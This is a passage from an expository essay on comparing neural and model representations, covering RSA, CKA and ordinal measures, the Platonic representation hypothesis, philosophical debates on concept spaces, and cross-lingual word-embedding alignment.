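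In the original, D is 2.3 times as far from A as C is. In the ordinal match, it is 5 times as far, but the six distances keep the same order. In the topological match, the order changes too, and B is closer to C than to A. The minimum spanning tree links A to B, B to C and C to D in all four systems.

CKA tests for a metric match, and Spearman RSA tests for an ordinal one. Measuring the overlap between spanning trees or sets of nearest neighbours tests for a topological match. Pearson RSA is slightly more lenient than CKA, because it also gives a perfect score if one system's distances all exceed the other's by the same amount. A perfect metric match guarantees a perfect ordinal match, which guarantees the same neighbours and the same tree, because these depend only on the order of the distances.

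### How much does the order of distances fix?

Cutzu and Edelman recovered the cross in their animal experiment using only the order of the similarities they measured in people. Their method, nonmetric multidimensional scaling, goes back to Shepard (1962). *The Analysis of Proximities* describes a program that reconstructs the positions of points from an unknown monotonic function of their distances, one that always rises or always falls as distance grows. This suits psychological data because people presumably confuse two stimuli less often the further apart they are, but no one knows in advance how quickly the errors fall.

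Meulman, in *Nonmetric Multidimensional Scaling*, explains how Shepard's procedure works. N points can satisfy any ranking of their distances exactly in N − 1 dimensions. The program flattens this arrangement into as few dimensions as it can, moving the points to keep the ranking nearly intact. Shepard's colleague Joseph Kruskal later defined a measure of the remaining mismatch, called stress, which adds up the squared differences between the distances in the flattened arrangement and the closest set of numbers that has the required ranking.

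When there are many stimuli, the order of the distances between them is surprisingly informative about their arrangement. Fifty stimuli have 1,225 pairwise distances, and ranking these gives 1,224 inequalities. A two-dimensional map of the stimuli has 100 coordinates, but four degrees of freedom only set its position, orientation and scale, so the inequalities constrain just 96 free numbers.

The reasoning is easiest to follow for points on a line from 0 to 1. Comparisons of the form "closer to this point than to that one" reveal the order of the points along the line. The first point past the middle is closer to 1 than to 0, so it is past the middle in every arrangement that satisfies the same comparisons. The last point before the middle likewise stays before it. The middle therefore always lies between these two points, and we can repeat the argument for quarters, eighths and so on. Ellenberg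 and Jain (2019), in *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding*, prove that if no gap is wider than 2α, every point is within 2α(log₂(1/α) + 3/2) of its true position, once we have rescaled or reflected the line. With about 500 evenly spread points, α is 0.001 and the error is at most 0.023.

*Uniqueness of Ordinal Embedding* (Kleindessner and Luxburg, 2014) proved the general result, which researchers had conjectured since the 1960s. If we know the order of all the distances among a large set of points, we can approximately reconstruct the points up to a shift, rotation, reflection and change of scale. *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding* (Arias-Castro, 2015) added the first estimates of how quickly the error shrinks as the number of points grows.

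An ordinal match over many stimuli can therefore be almost as demanding as a metric one, but only if the points fill their space without large gaps. Ellenberg and Jain give an example with half the points near 0 and half near 1. Moving the second group 1,000 units further away leaves the order of the distances unchanged. Real data often have gaps like this, such as the one between animate and inanimate objects in the inferotemporal cortex, and the order of the distances may reveal little about how wide those gaps are.

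Filling a high-dimensional space also takes many points. For n random points in d dimensions, the largest gaps shrink roughly as n^(−1/d), so gaps of about 0.1 require around 100 points in two dimensions and 10 billion in ten. *Recovering metric from full ordinal information* (2015) adds that the error also includes a constant factor that grows with the number of dimensions. Many analyses also rescale each pattern to length 1, which puts all of them on the surface of a sphere. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (2026) points out that the earlier proofs do not directly apply to this case.

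When a system has nearly as many dimensions as there are stimuli, the order of the distances hardly restricts their ratios. For example, a system with three units could respond to A, B, C and D with patterns whose distances are 101, 103, 107, 102, 106 and 104, in the order of the table. These have the same ranking as the original distances, but every pair of stimuli is almost equally far apart. Pearson and Spearman RSA both give a score of 1, while CKA is about 0.63. Since activation spaces usually have many more units than an experiment has stimuli, a rank correlation in RSA can be much weaker evidence of matching distances than the theorems suggest.

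### Counting triplets and quadruplets

Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, propose counting agreements because a rank correlation of, say, 0.6 has no simple meaning. Their triplet similarity index (TSI) is the share of comparisons of the form "is A closer to B or to C?" on which two systems agree. The quadruplet similarity index (QSI) is the same measure for "is A closer to B than C is to D?", where all four stimuli are different. The ordinal match in the table scores 1 on both indices, while the topological match has a TSI of 0.75 and a QSI of 0.33.

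Unrelated systems score about 0.5 on both indices if ties are rare, however many units or stimuli there are, so wide networks don't get the advantage they have with CKA. Outliers also matter less. When Soares and colleagues moved 2% of 1,000 points far away, CKA eventually fell almost to zero while TSI stayed at about 0.94.

If there are no ties, a TSI of 1 is equivalent to agreement on every stimulus's k nearest neighbours for every k. An ordinal match therefore differs from a topological match partly in how many neighbourhood sizes a researcher checks.

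TSI can miss changes that QSI detects. In one of the paper's examples, four points lie at 0, 1, D and D + 2, where D is very large. Reducing the last gap from 2 to 1 leaves TSI at 1 but lowers QSI to 1/3. The drop in QSI exaggerates the change, because two of the three comparisons fail only because they become exact ties. If the gap shrank to 1.1 instead, QSI would still be 1.

When Soares and colleagues shuffle the points inside one of two very distant clusters, CKA stays close to 1. A high score on a metric measure such as CKA therefore doesn't guarantee that the distances in two representations have the same order.

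### Topological RSA

Lin and Kriegeskorte (2023), in *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, ask how much of an RDM researchers can discard. They argue that differences among very small distances are mostly noise. Differences among very large ones may not matter either, because moving two patterns further apart doesn't help a readout that can already tell them apart perfectly. Their method, topological RSA, therefore uses a lower threshold l and an upper threshold u. It replaces each distance d with

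- 0 if d ≤ l,
- (d − l)/(u − l) if d is between l and u, and
- 1 if d ≥ u.

If the thresholds almost coincide, the result is little more than a list of which stimuli are neighbours. If l is 0 and u is the largest distance, the result is the ordinary RDM, apart from scale. Lin and Kriegeskorte convert distances to ranks first, so they compare an ordinal match with a topological one and don't test metric matches.

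They used existing fMRI data from 24 people who had viewed 62 images of faces, objects and places. They tried to identify each of eight visual regions in one person by finding the closest average matrix from the other 23. The best results came from setting l at the 40th percentile of distances and u at the 65th, which keeps graded distances for only about a quarter of the 1,891 pairs of images. But the advantage over ordinary RSA was not significant. Settings that emphasised topology and settings that emphasised geometry did about equally well (p = 0.43), while settings that kept only the closest neighbours did worse than either.

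Lin and Kriegeskorte also tried to identify layers across ten copies of a nine-layer image classifier, each trained from different starting weights. Both kinds of setting again did about equally well at low noise, but geometry did better at higher noise.

Most of the information that distinguishes one region from another therefore remains after heavy thresholding. The discarded distances may still carry content. For example, if all eight regions preserved the same fine differences among faces, those differences would not help to identify a region, so discarding them would not affect the result of this test.

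Ordinary RSA can also miss topology. Lin and Kriegeskorte imagine 40 stimuli whose patterns lie along a figure of eight. The shape has two holes if the line crosses itself, but is a single loop if one strand passes just above the other without touching. The two shapes have nearly the same RDM, even though a path can switch strands at the centre only in the first.

### What do vision and language models share?

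When Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance, the trend in CKA weakened, but agreement between vision and language models on nearest neighbours still rose with model size. They concluded that if models converge on a shared representation of the world, they do so only in local neighbourhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Nearest-neighbour measures are local and ignore exact distances, whereas CKA is global and uses them.

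To separate local from global structure, You and colleagues compared each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models (204 pairs) on 1,024 images and their accompanying texts from Wikipedia. The language models came from the BLOOMZ, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models included supervised ImageNet classifiers, MAE, DINOv2 and versions of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. The local measure was the average share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that were the same in both models. The global measure was the share of the 1,023 links in one model's minimum spanning tree that also appeared in the other's.

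You and colleagues then added a requirement that distances agree. They multiplied each shared link by

exp(−|ln d₁ − ln d₂| / τ),

where d₁ and d₂ are the link's lengths in the two models, after dividing each by the 90th percentile of that model's distances. A smaller τ makes the test stricter. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link counts for 0.91 when τ is 1, for 0.39 when τ is 0.1, and for less than 0.0001 when τ is 0.01. For every measure, they took the best-matching pair of layers and corrected for chance by shuffling, as Gröger and colleagues had.

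Without the distance requirement, all 204 pairs matched significantly better than chance on both measures, and larger models generally matched better. At τ = 0.1, the average local score fell to 39% of its original value and the global score to 35%. At τ = 0.01, both were below 6%. Scores inevitably fall somewhat because a smaller τ reduces the weight of every mismatch. You and colleagues therefore also tested whether larger models still matched better than smaller ones from the same family. The table gives the average rank correlation between model size and score.

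| Models that vary in size | Measure | No distance requirement | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Local | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Language | Global | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Vision | Local | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Vision | Global | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.59 | −0.17 |

All four correlations fell significantly between τ = 1 and τ = 0.0001. The scores fell similarly when You and colleagues compared cosine similarities instead of distances, when they estimated distances along a curved surface, and when they tested 143 pairs of video and language models.

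This is good evidence that neighbourhoods converge more than distances do. The evidence for global convergence is weaker, because most links in a spanning tree are short. If the items formed two distant clusters, all but one of the 1,023 links would stay inside a cluster. Two models could then join the clusters at different places, and their trees could still differ by only one link. This may be partly why the local and global scores correlate at 0.97 across the 204 pairs. You et al. acknowledge that their tree captures only one form of global structure.

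The study also leaves out the ordinal grade. Two models could rank all the distances identically and still fail the strict test, for example if one model's distances were the squares of the other's. TSI and QSI could be used to test for this kind of match. Soares and colleagues found that both indices rose with model size across three CLIP models, which suggests that rankings can converge as well. But CLIP's training directly rewards agreement between images and text, so this is weak evidence about models trained separately.

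### What content could each grade support?

The grade matters to content because it determines what counts as an error. Suppose the original activities in the first table are the positions of four villages along a road, in kilometres, and a traveller's brain states have the spacing of the ordinal match. If the distances among these states represent relative distances along the road, the traveller represents D as five times as far from A as C is, which is false. If only the order of those distances represents anything, the traveller represents D as further from A than C is, which is true. States with the spacing of the topological match would still be accurate about which villages are next to each other, but wrong about whether B is closer to A or to C.

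An ordinal match can therefore support content such as "more like A than B", but not "twice as far". Ellenberg and Jain make a similar point about a list of words, half colours and half animals. People reliably judge that red is more like blue than like a bird, but if a map of the words places "bird" ten times as far from "red" as "blue" is, those judgments don't support the figure.

With hundreds of closely spaced shades of grey, the ordinal facts would together imply approximate ratios. But a system can represent each of these facts without representing the ratios. To represent the ratios, it would need a readout that combines the comparisons.

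A topological match supports only claims about adjacency and connection, such as which station comes next on an underground line. The uneven scale of an underground diagram is not an error, because the diagram is not meant to show distance.

### Can a theory choose the grade after seeing the data?

A theory is hard to refute if its proponent accepts a metric match when there is one, an ordinal match when there isn't, and a topological match when both fail. With four stimuli, two unrelated systems have a 1 in 720 chance of ranking the six distances identically, if all rankings are equally likely. They have about a 1 in 16 chance of sharing a particular chain of links, such as A–B–C–D.

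Lin and Kriegeskorte warn about the same problem with thresholds. They recommend setting l and u in advance, choosing them with independent data, or testing a few settings and correcting for the number of tests. They also ask researchers to report any search for settings. These precautions prevent false positives, but they don't determine which grade is relevant to content. You et al. reported all their levels of strictness, so selective reporting doesn't explain their result. But each model might use its own exact distances, even if those differ from every other model's, so the fact that models share only neighbourhoods doesn't show that they represent only neighbourhoods.

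Evidence about how a system uses the structure is a better basis for the choice. A thermostat that switches a heater on whenever its strip is less curved than a fixed threshold uses only the order of the curvatures. We could change the spacing between them without affecting when the heater comes on, as long as we kept their order. A controller that supplies heat in proportion to the difference between the strip's curvature and a set value also uses the spacing. The same change would make it supply the wrong amount of heat. We can learn this by changing the spacing and observing the heater, before we compare any curvature with a temperature.

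## If two networks have the same geometry, do they share content?

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that concepts are positions in the activation space of a brain or network, and that two concepts are more similar in meaning the closer their positions are. In his example, each face is a point in a space whose axes stand for features such as the width of the nose, so faces that look alike are near each other. His drawing has three axes, but he thought people's real space for faces probably has at least twenty. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, credit the proposal with explaining several findings in psychology, including that different people tend to agree about which things are similar, and that people identify a word faster if they have just seen a related one.

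No two brains have the same number of neurons, the same wiring and the same history, so their activation spaces have different axes, and it is unclear what would make a position in one the same as a position in the other. In a 1992 book, the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued that two people could share a space of concepts only if its axes had the same meanings for both of them. But the theory was supposed to explain that kind of sameness of meaning.

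Fodor and Lepore also objected that the proposal leads to holism, the view that the content of each of a person's thoughts depends on the content of all the others. If a concept's position relative to other concepts fixes its meaning, what someone means by "dog" depends partly on what she means by "lightbulb". They thought this would make communication and language learning impossible, since no two people have exactly the same set of concepts.

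### What gives the axes their meaning?

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, return to the example of faces. Distances in the space may predict which faces people find similar if one axis stands for the width of the nose, but not if that axis stands for the weight of the face's owner. So something other than positions in the space has to determine what each axis stands for. We could give each axis a position in a further space, but then the axes of that space would need meanings too.

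Fodor and Lepore read Churchland as answering that the axes get their meaning from what causes activity along them. They reply that if a causal relation to red things can make an axis stand for red, then a causal relation to dogs can make a concept stand for dogs, and the concept's position in the space isn't needed to explain its content.

This objection works well against the view that a concept's position fixes all of its content, but less well against the view that position fixes some of it. Once causes have tied two curvatures of a thermostat's strip to particular temperatures, resemblance can determine which temperatures the curvatures in between represent. To rule out the weaker view, Fodor and Lepore would have to show that every concept has a suitable causal relation of its own, including concepts of things the person has never encountered.

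### Comparing distances instead of positions

Laakso and Cottrell accept that a concept's relations to other concepts fix its content, but deny that this prevents us from comparing two spaces. They propose that points in two spaces represent the same thing if and only if they stand in the same distance relations to the other points in their spaces, so the axes don't matter. They therefore correlate the distances among one network's hidden-layer patterns with the corresponding distances in the other network. This is RSA, though Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced the term ten years later.

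They tested the method on the colour-sorting task that O'Brien and Opie later borrowed, with 627 samples and five colour labels. A journal version of the work followed in 2000. Each network received the samples in one of four encodings, which Laakso and Cottrell compare to the sense organs of different species:

- The "real" encoding gave the light reflected at 12 wavelengths as decimals between 0 and 1.
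- The binary encoding wrote the same 12 values as eight-digit binary numbers, which takes 96 input units.
- The Gaussian encoding turned each value into a bump of activity across five units.
- The sequential encoding gave only the sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627, with one unit per digit.

In the first experiment, all the networks had three hidden units. Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks on each encoding, from different starting weights.

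| What they compared | Correlation between distances |
|---|---|
| Input patterns, real and Gaussian | Nearly 1 |
| Input patterns, binary and either of those | About 0.6 |
| Input patterns, sequential and any other | Close to 0 |
| Hidden layers, same encoding | Above 0.87 |
| Hidden layers, across real, binary and Gaussian | Above 0.8 |
| Hidden layers, sequential and any other | Somewhat lower |

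The second experiment varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 10 and used only the sequential encoding and a longer version of the real one, with 61 wavelengths. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among the rest, networks of different sizes with the same encoding had an average correlation of 0.93. The hidden layers were not just copying the input, because distances in them correlated with distances in the input at only 0.23 for the real encoding and 0.33 for the sequential one. Hidden layers of networks with different encodings correlated at only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this low correlation mainly to shorter training.

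These results show that, contrary to the claim that no comparison is possible, we can measure how similarly two networks arrange their responses even if they have different numbers of units and different inputs. But the correlation describes each space as a whole, so two networks could score 0.93 even if one of them has purple in an unusual place. We would need to check the distances from each colour separately before concluding that a particular concept is the same in both.

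### How much of the match comes from the labels?

All these networks learned the same five labels, which could explain much of their agreement. Suppose two networks each group the samples into five tight clusters of equal size, one per label, but arrange the clusters in unrelated ways. In both networks, the same fifth of the pairs have distances close to zero because their samples share a label. If the distances between clusters have a standard deviation of 20% of their mean, the two sets of distances will still correlate at about 0.83 on average. Laakso and Cottrell's correlations are only slightly higher than this in some cases, so they are weak evidence that the networks agree on anything beyond the labels, such as whether red is closer to yellow or to blue.

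One way to test this is to correlate only the distances between samples with different labels. Another is to train networks on the same samples with the five labels assigned at random. If those networks agreed with one another just as closely, their agreement would not depend on how similar the colours are.

The sequential networks' inputs contain no measurements of light. A sample's number is informative only because someone had sorted the list by colour, with 115 reds first, then 120 yellows and so on. In the first experiment, these networks nonetheless developed distances that partly matched those of networks with spectral inputs. They could be described as representing colours, because their outputs are colour labels, or as representing positions in a list, with the outputs marking off ranges of it. The distances are the same on both descriptions, so they can't be used to decide which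 is right.

### Neural spaces and semantic spaces

Churchland called Laakso and Cottrell's work "a decisive answer" to the challenge. Fodor and Lepore replied that he had confused two kinds of space. A neural space represents activation, with one axis per neuron. A semantic space has one axis per property, and a position on the axis is the degree to which the person takes something to have that property. Because Laakso and Cottrell compare neural spaces, Fodor and Lepore think the work addresses how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states. They liken this to asking how valves and transistors can both be amplifiers, and think it has nothing in particular to do with meaning.

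They also argue that the same activity can have different functions in different brains. Suppose a certain state of a group of neurons has the function of making an animal flee. If we put the same neurons, with the same connections to one another, into a larger brain, the state might not keep that function, because its function depends on what else the neurons connect to. The distances among the group's states could be identical in the two brains even though only one brain uses that state to produce flight.

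Dujmović and colleagues illustrate the problem in their supplement with two people's concepts of a dog. One person places dogs by size and speed, as small and moderately fast, and the other by usefulness and furriness, as slightly useful and moderately furry. Dogs have the same position in both spaces, but the two people think of them quite differently.

Fodor and Lepore go further and claim that similarity between concepts is undefined if the semantic spaces have different numbers of axes. Suppose one person places rocks by hardness, colour and weight. Another uses the same three axes plus one for how alive things are, and thinks that rocks are more alive than turtles. Fodor and Lepore see no principled way to say how similar the two people's concepts of a rock are.

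This claim seems too strong. Suppose both people place rocks 0.1 from bricks and 0.3 from turtles on the three shared axes. On the extra axis, the second person gives rocks 0.9, turtles 0.5 and bricks 0. For her, rocks are now √(0.1² + 0.9²) = 0.91 from bricks but only √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.50 from turtles. Laakso and Cottrell's method would detect this difference, because the order of the distances has changed. It wouldn't show whether she has a different concept of a rock or the same concept and some odd beliefs about rocks. Fodor and Lepore doubt that anyone can separate meaning from belief in a principled way, and a table of distances doesn't help us do so.

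They also argue that a measure of similarity would be of little use even if we had one, because a desire and a belief explain an action only if they concern the same thing. Someone who wants a diamond has no reason to enter a shop she believes sells only imitations, however similar the stones are. This is right about attitudes that combine in one person's reasoning, but Laakso and Cottrell compare different individuals, and rough similarity may be enough for two people to understand each other most of the time.

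### Faces and colours

In the thesis *Representation in Neural Networks*, Townsend (2023) tested the accounts of Churchland and of O'Brien and Opie on a broad range of networks. Townsend extended Laakso and Cottrell's method and applied it to face-recognition and colour-sorting networks. Opie and O'Brien supervised the thesis, but its results only partly favour their theory.

The colour networks developed consistent arrangements that depended on the task and matched the relations in people's colour judgments. In the face networks, the relations between categories could vary from network to network, and Townsend concludes that they may be artificial rather than based on how similar the faces look.

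One plausible reason for the difference is that labels for individual faces give a network no information about which faces are alike. If a network has a separate output for each person, it can place two similar-looking people far apart without losing accuracy. Colours might constrain a network more, because reflectance spectra change gradually from one colour to the next. A structural theory is compatible with both results if the arrangement of faces is either inaccurate or represents nothing. Choosing between these options requires knowing whether the network represents similarity among faces at all.

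### Clusters or distances?

In his doctoral thesis, *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, Nicholas Shea (2003) argues that earlier attempts to explain networks in terms of content went wrong because they had a bad theory of the vehicles, the things that carry content. On his view, the vehicles are clusters of patterns in a hidden layer's activation space. All the patterns in the cluster for red count as instances of the same representation, much as different people's handwritten As are all instances of one letter. A cluster's content depends on the network's inputs and outputs, and partly on the circumstances in which the cluster developed. Because training can produce a cluster where there was none, Shea can explain how a network acquires an entirely new representation.

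Two networks with the same clusters in different arrangements can share content on Shea's account but not on a structural one. Suppose networks M and N both sort red, yellow and blue cards perfectly, and each has one hidden unit. In M, the clusters are centred on activities of 0 for red, 1 for yellow and 5 for blue. In N, they are centred on 0 for red, 5 for yellow and 1 for blue. The distances between cluster centres in M and N correlate at −0.85, so Laakso and Cottrell's criterion implies that the networks represent the cards differently. Shea's account implies that corresponding clusters have the same content if they have the same inputs, outputs and training history.

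If we add some noise to the hidden unit, M will tend to mistake red for yellow and N will tend to mistake red for blue, because red is closer to yellow in M and to blue in N. These errors don't settle whether the networks share content, because a defender of clusters can explain them by the vehicles alone. People misread "cat" as "car" because the words look similar, and no one infers that the words have similar meanings.

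A better test is whether the system benefits from the distances. Suppose we teach M a new response to red cards, and it extends the response to yellow ones because the two clusters are close together. If this tends to work because red and yellow surfaces are alike in a way that matters to the task, then the distances explain a success that cluster membership doesn't. But if later layers respond only to which cluster a pattern belongs to, we could move the clusters further apart without affecting anything the network does, and we would have little reason to think that the distances have content.

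If Townsend's face networks recognised faces equally well despite having different arrangements, then the arrangement probably didn't carry content needed for that task, and the clusters would be better candidates for carrying it. The colour results don't favour either account, because networks with the same clusters in the same arrangement are consistent with both.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

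Laakso and Cottrell's networks all learned one small task. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a much broader claim, the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that large models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world as they become more capable, even if they differ in architecture, training data or whether they process images or text. They argued that photographs and sentences are both products of the same world, so a model that learns to predict either well has to pick up the same underlying structure. Their main evidence was that more capable vision and language models agree more closely on which items are similar.

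Corrected comparisons published in 2026 by Gröger and colleagues and by You and colleagues indicate that models converge much more on which items are related than on how far apart the items are. If shared geometry were enough for shared content, the models would share contents such as "a lemon is more like a lime than most things are", but few about exact degrees of similarity.

### From agreement to the world

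The hypothesis is that models agree and that they do so because they represent the same world. Evidence that they agree is weaker evidence for this explanation, because models can also agree for other reasons. The photographs and texts they learn from reflect people's choices about what to photograph and what to mention. Some vision models learned from category labels that people had assigned, and others, such as CLIP, from captions. Many vision and language models are also transformers, and models of the same kind often have similar training objectives. Any of these factors could give two models a common structure that isn't in the things they are supposed to represent.

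A simple calculation shows how little agreement alone can tell us. Suppose the distances in each model are the sum of three independent parts. One part follows relations in the world and has variance W. Another comes from something the models share, such as the habits of people who write captions, and has variance B. The last is specific to the model and has variance E. The correlation between two such models is then

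(W + B) / (W + B + E).

If E is 1, the models correlate at 0.75 with each other both when W is 3 and B is 0 and when W is 0 and B is 3. Their correlation with the world is 0.87 in the first case and 0 in the second. A rise in the correlation between models as they get larger doesn't separate the two cases either. If larger models have less variation of their own, so that E falls to 0.5, the correlation between them rises to 0.86 in both cases.

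Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that real models are unlikely to be at the second extreme. Larger models are also better at predicting new text and images, which would be surprising if their shared structure had nothing to do with the world. Agreement between vision and language models is stronger evidence than agreement between two language models, because pixels and words have so little in common that the format of the data can't easily explain it. So some of the shared structure probably reflects the world. But learning people's habits of description also helps a model predict text, so better prediction doesn't show how much of the shared structure comes from the world.

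Agreement is also a poor standard for content because models can agree and be wrong. If most captions and labels grouped whales with fish, models that learned from them would probably place whales near fish. That arrangement would be false if it represented how closely animals are related, no matter how many models shared it, but fairly accurate if it represented how similar their shapes are. Which one it represents depends on what the models use the distances for.

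The causes of agreement are easier to investigate. Researchers can vary the data, the architecture and the objective one at a time and see which change reduces the match most. They could also generate images and texts from a simulated world in which the relations among objects are known, then change how the texts describe some of those relations without changing the objects. If the language models' distances followed the descriptions and the vision models' distances followed the objects, their agreement would fall for exactly those relations, and we would know that the language models' distances had reflected the way people write.

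## Do matching word spaces across languages show shared meaning?

A correlation between distances compares two spaces as wholes, whereas translation tests individual words, which can be checked against a bilingual dictionary. Since 2013, researchers have been able to translate many words by rotating one language's space of word vectors onto another's. Some programs do this without being given any translated words. This seems to be good evidence that the matching words share a meaning, although the vectors come entirely from patterns of word use in text.

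### How words become vectors

A word embedding gives each word a vector, often of 300 numbers, that depends on which words occur near it in a large body of text. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, describe a method called skip-gram, in which a small neural network is trained to predict the neighbours of each word. Every word has two vectors, v for its use as the middle word and u for its use as a neighbour. The network's estimate of the probability of finding word i near word j is proportional to exp(uᵢ · vⱼ). Training adjusts the vectors to raise the estimated probability of the actual neighbours. "School" and "university" have similar neighbours, so training moves their vectors close together.

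Skip-gram is roughly a way of compressing a table of word pairs. Each entry is the logarithm of how much more often one word occurs near another than in the corpus overall. If "drink" makes up 1 in 1,000 words overall but 1 in 50 of the words near "tea", the entry for that pair is ln 20, or about 3.0. The row for "coffee" will be similar. The table contains no information about tea or coffee except which words people write near their names.

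### Rotating one language onto another

If two networks learn from English and Spanish separately, the first number in an English vector does not correspond to the first number in a Spanish one. Mikolov and colleagues therefore fitted a linear map between the spaces. They translated the 5,000 most common words in the source language with Google Translate, then looked for the matrix W that minimises the sum of ‖Wxᵢ − zᵢ‖², where xᵢ is a word's vector and zᵢ is its translation's vector. To translate a new word, the program multiplies the word's vector by W and picks the word in the other language whose vector is closest in direction to the result.

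Later researchers usually require W to be orthogonal, which means that it can rotate or reflect the space but not stretch it. An orthogonal map keeps all the distances within a language, so it can fit well only if the two languages have nearly the same distances among the seed words. Finding the best one is called the Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. If X and Y contain the vectors of the seed words and their translations in matching columns, then

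W = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of YXᵀ.

The decomposition splits YXᵀ into a rotation or reflection, a stretch (Σ) and another rotation or reflection. The solution leaves out the stretch.

The table shows an example with two dimensions instead of 300. The seed dictionary contains only "cat" and "dog".

| Words | English vector | After the map | Spanish vector |
|---|---|---|---|
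| cat, *gato* | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (−1, 2) |
| dog, *perro* | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) | (−1, 3) |
| lorry, *camión* | (−1, 2) | (−2, −1) | (−1.9, −1.2) |

The best map is a quarter turn anticlockwise, which changes (a, b) to (−b, a). It puts "lorry" about 0.22 from *camión* and more than 3 from the other two Spanish words, so the program translates it correctly. If the seed dictionary contained only "cat", a reflection would fit just as well, but it would put "lorry" at (2, 1), on the opposite side of the space from *camión*. Both maps preserve the distances among the words, so a second known pair is needed to rule out the reflection.

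Mikolov and colleagues tested their map on the next 1,000 most common words. With corpora of 84 to 575 million words, the map's top-ranked translation was correct for 33% of words from English to Spanish and 27% from English to Czech. Picking the word with the most similar spelling was correct for 13% and 5%. With billions of words of news, accuracy for Spanish rose to 53%, and the correct word was among the top five 75% of the time. Accuracy was only 10% from English to Vietnamese, and 24% from Vietnamese to English. These figures are somewhat too low because the researchers counted synonyms as errors. For example, they marked *oraciones* wrong as a translation of "prayers" because Google gave *rezo*.

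Other errors are more revealing. The three top candidate translations of *imperio* (empire) were "dictatorship", "imperialism" and "tyranny". For *millas* (miles), two spellings of "kilometres" ranked above "miles". People write about miles and kilometres in much the same way, although the words stand for different lengths.

### Alignment with no dictionary

Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, showed that a program can find the map without any known word pairs. It first trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell English vectors rotated by W from real Spanish ones, while adjusting W to make this as hard as possible. The method relies on the distinctive shape of the cloud of vectors, much as someone can fit a jigsaw piece with the picture face down. The program then finds pairs of common words that are each other's nearest neighbours,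 treats them as a dictionary and solves the Procrustes problem. It also corrects for "hubs", words whose vectors are close to those of very many others.

Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018) tried the same method on six more languages in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*. The table gives the percentage of 1,500 English test words for which the program's first choice was right. The first six rows come from Conneau and colleagues, who used a 5,000-word dictionary for comparison. The other rows come from Søgaard and colleagues, who instead used words spelled the same in both languages.

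| English to | With known pairs | Without known pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.4 | 81.7 |
| French | 81.1 | 82.3 |
| German | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| Russian | 51.7 | 44.0 |
| Chinese | 42.7 | 32.5 |
| Esperanto | 29.3 | 28.2 |
| Polish | 52.6 | 46.8 |
| Hungarian | 46.6 | 45.1 |
| Turkish | 39.2 | 32.7 |
| Greek | 43.0 | 0.1 |
| Estonian | 31.5 | 0.0 |
| Finnish | 28.0 | 0.1 |

The results for Spanish, French and German are impressive because the program had to choose from 200,000 words and had no translations to learn from.

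### Why does alignment fail?

The original program missed a usable match between the English and Finnish word spaces, so the zeros at the bottom of the table don't show that Finnish words have no English equivalents. With different random starts, about one run in ten did as well for Greek, Estonian and Finnish as for Turkish. Li, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, trace similar failures, such as English to Japanese, to a first rough alignment too poor for later steps to improve. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes another method that does align English with Finnish. It starts by matching words that have similar ordered lists of similarities to other words in their own language.

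Alignment can also fail when the words mean the same things. Søgaard and colleagues got almost no correct translations from English to Spanish when the two corpora came from different fields, such as parliamentary debates and medical documents. Accuracy also fell from 82% to zero when they made the Spanish vectors with a different training algorithm, even though this doesn't change what the Spanish words mean. High scores also depend partly on both corpora being about the same things. When Conneau and colleagues switched from general web text to Wikipedia, English-to-Italian accuracy rose from 45% to 64%, mostly because of the change of corpus.

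How well two word spaces match also depends on how much text they were trained on. In *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020) aligned two English spaces, one trained on the full English Wikipedia and the other on a sample of it. Every common word matched itself only when the sample reached about a million sentences, and rarer words needed five million. Most Wikipedias in small languages are shorter than that, so some of these languages' poor results would occur even if their words corresponded perfectly to English ones.

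Vulić and colleagues also compared Spanish with Basque. They scored each test word 1 if the right English match came first, ½ if it came second, and so on, then averaged the scores.

| Text for Spanish and Basque | Spanish | Basque | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Wikipedias | 0.757 | 0.466 | 0.291 |
| Similar amounts on the same topics | 0.663 | 0.420 | 0.243 |
| The same, without word endings | 0.533 | 0.404 | 0.129 |

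Differences in the texts and in word endings therefore account for more than half of the gap. But the gap shrank mainly because the Spanish results got worse, so the experiment doesn't show that Basque would do as well as Spanish with more Basque text.

Some differences between languages are real. Spanish *dedo* covers both fingers and toes, so no English word matches it exactly. Vulić and colleagues think such cases are fairly rare, and they don't claim to have settled whether languages shape their speakers' concepts. The match between word spaces is also only approximate. Søgaard and colleagues took ten samples of common English nouns and linked each noun to its nearest neighbours. The Spanish translations had the same pattern of links in only one sample. *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation* (2018) reports that the best linear map varies between neighbourhoods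 of words, and varies more the further apart they are.

### Translation between embedding models

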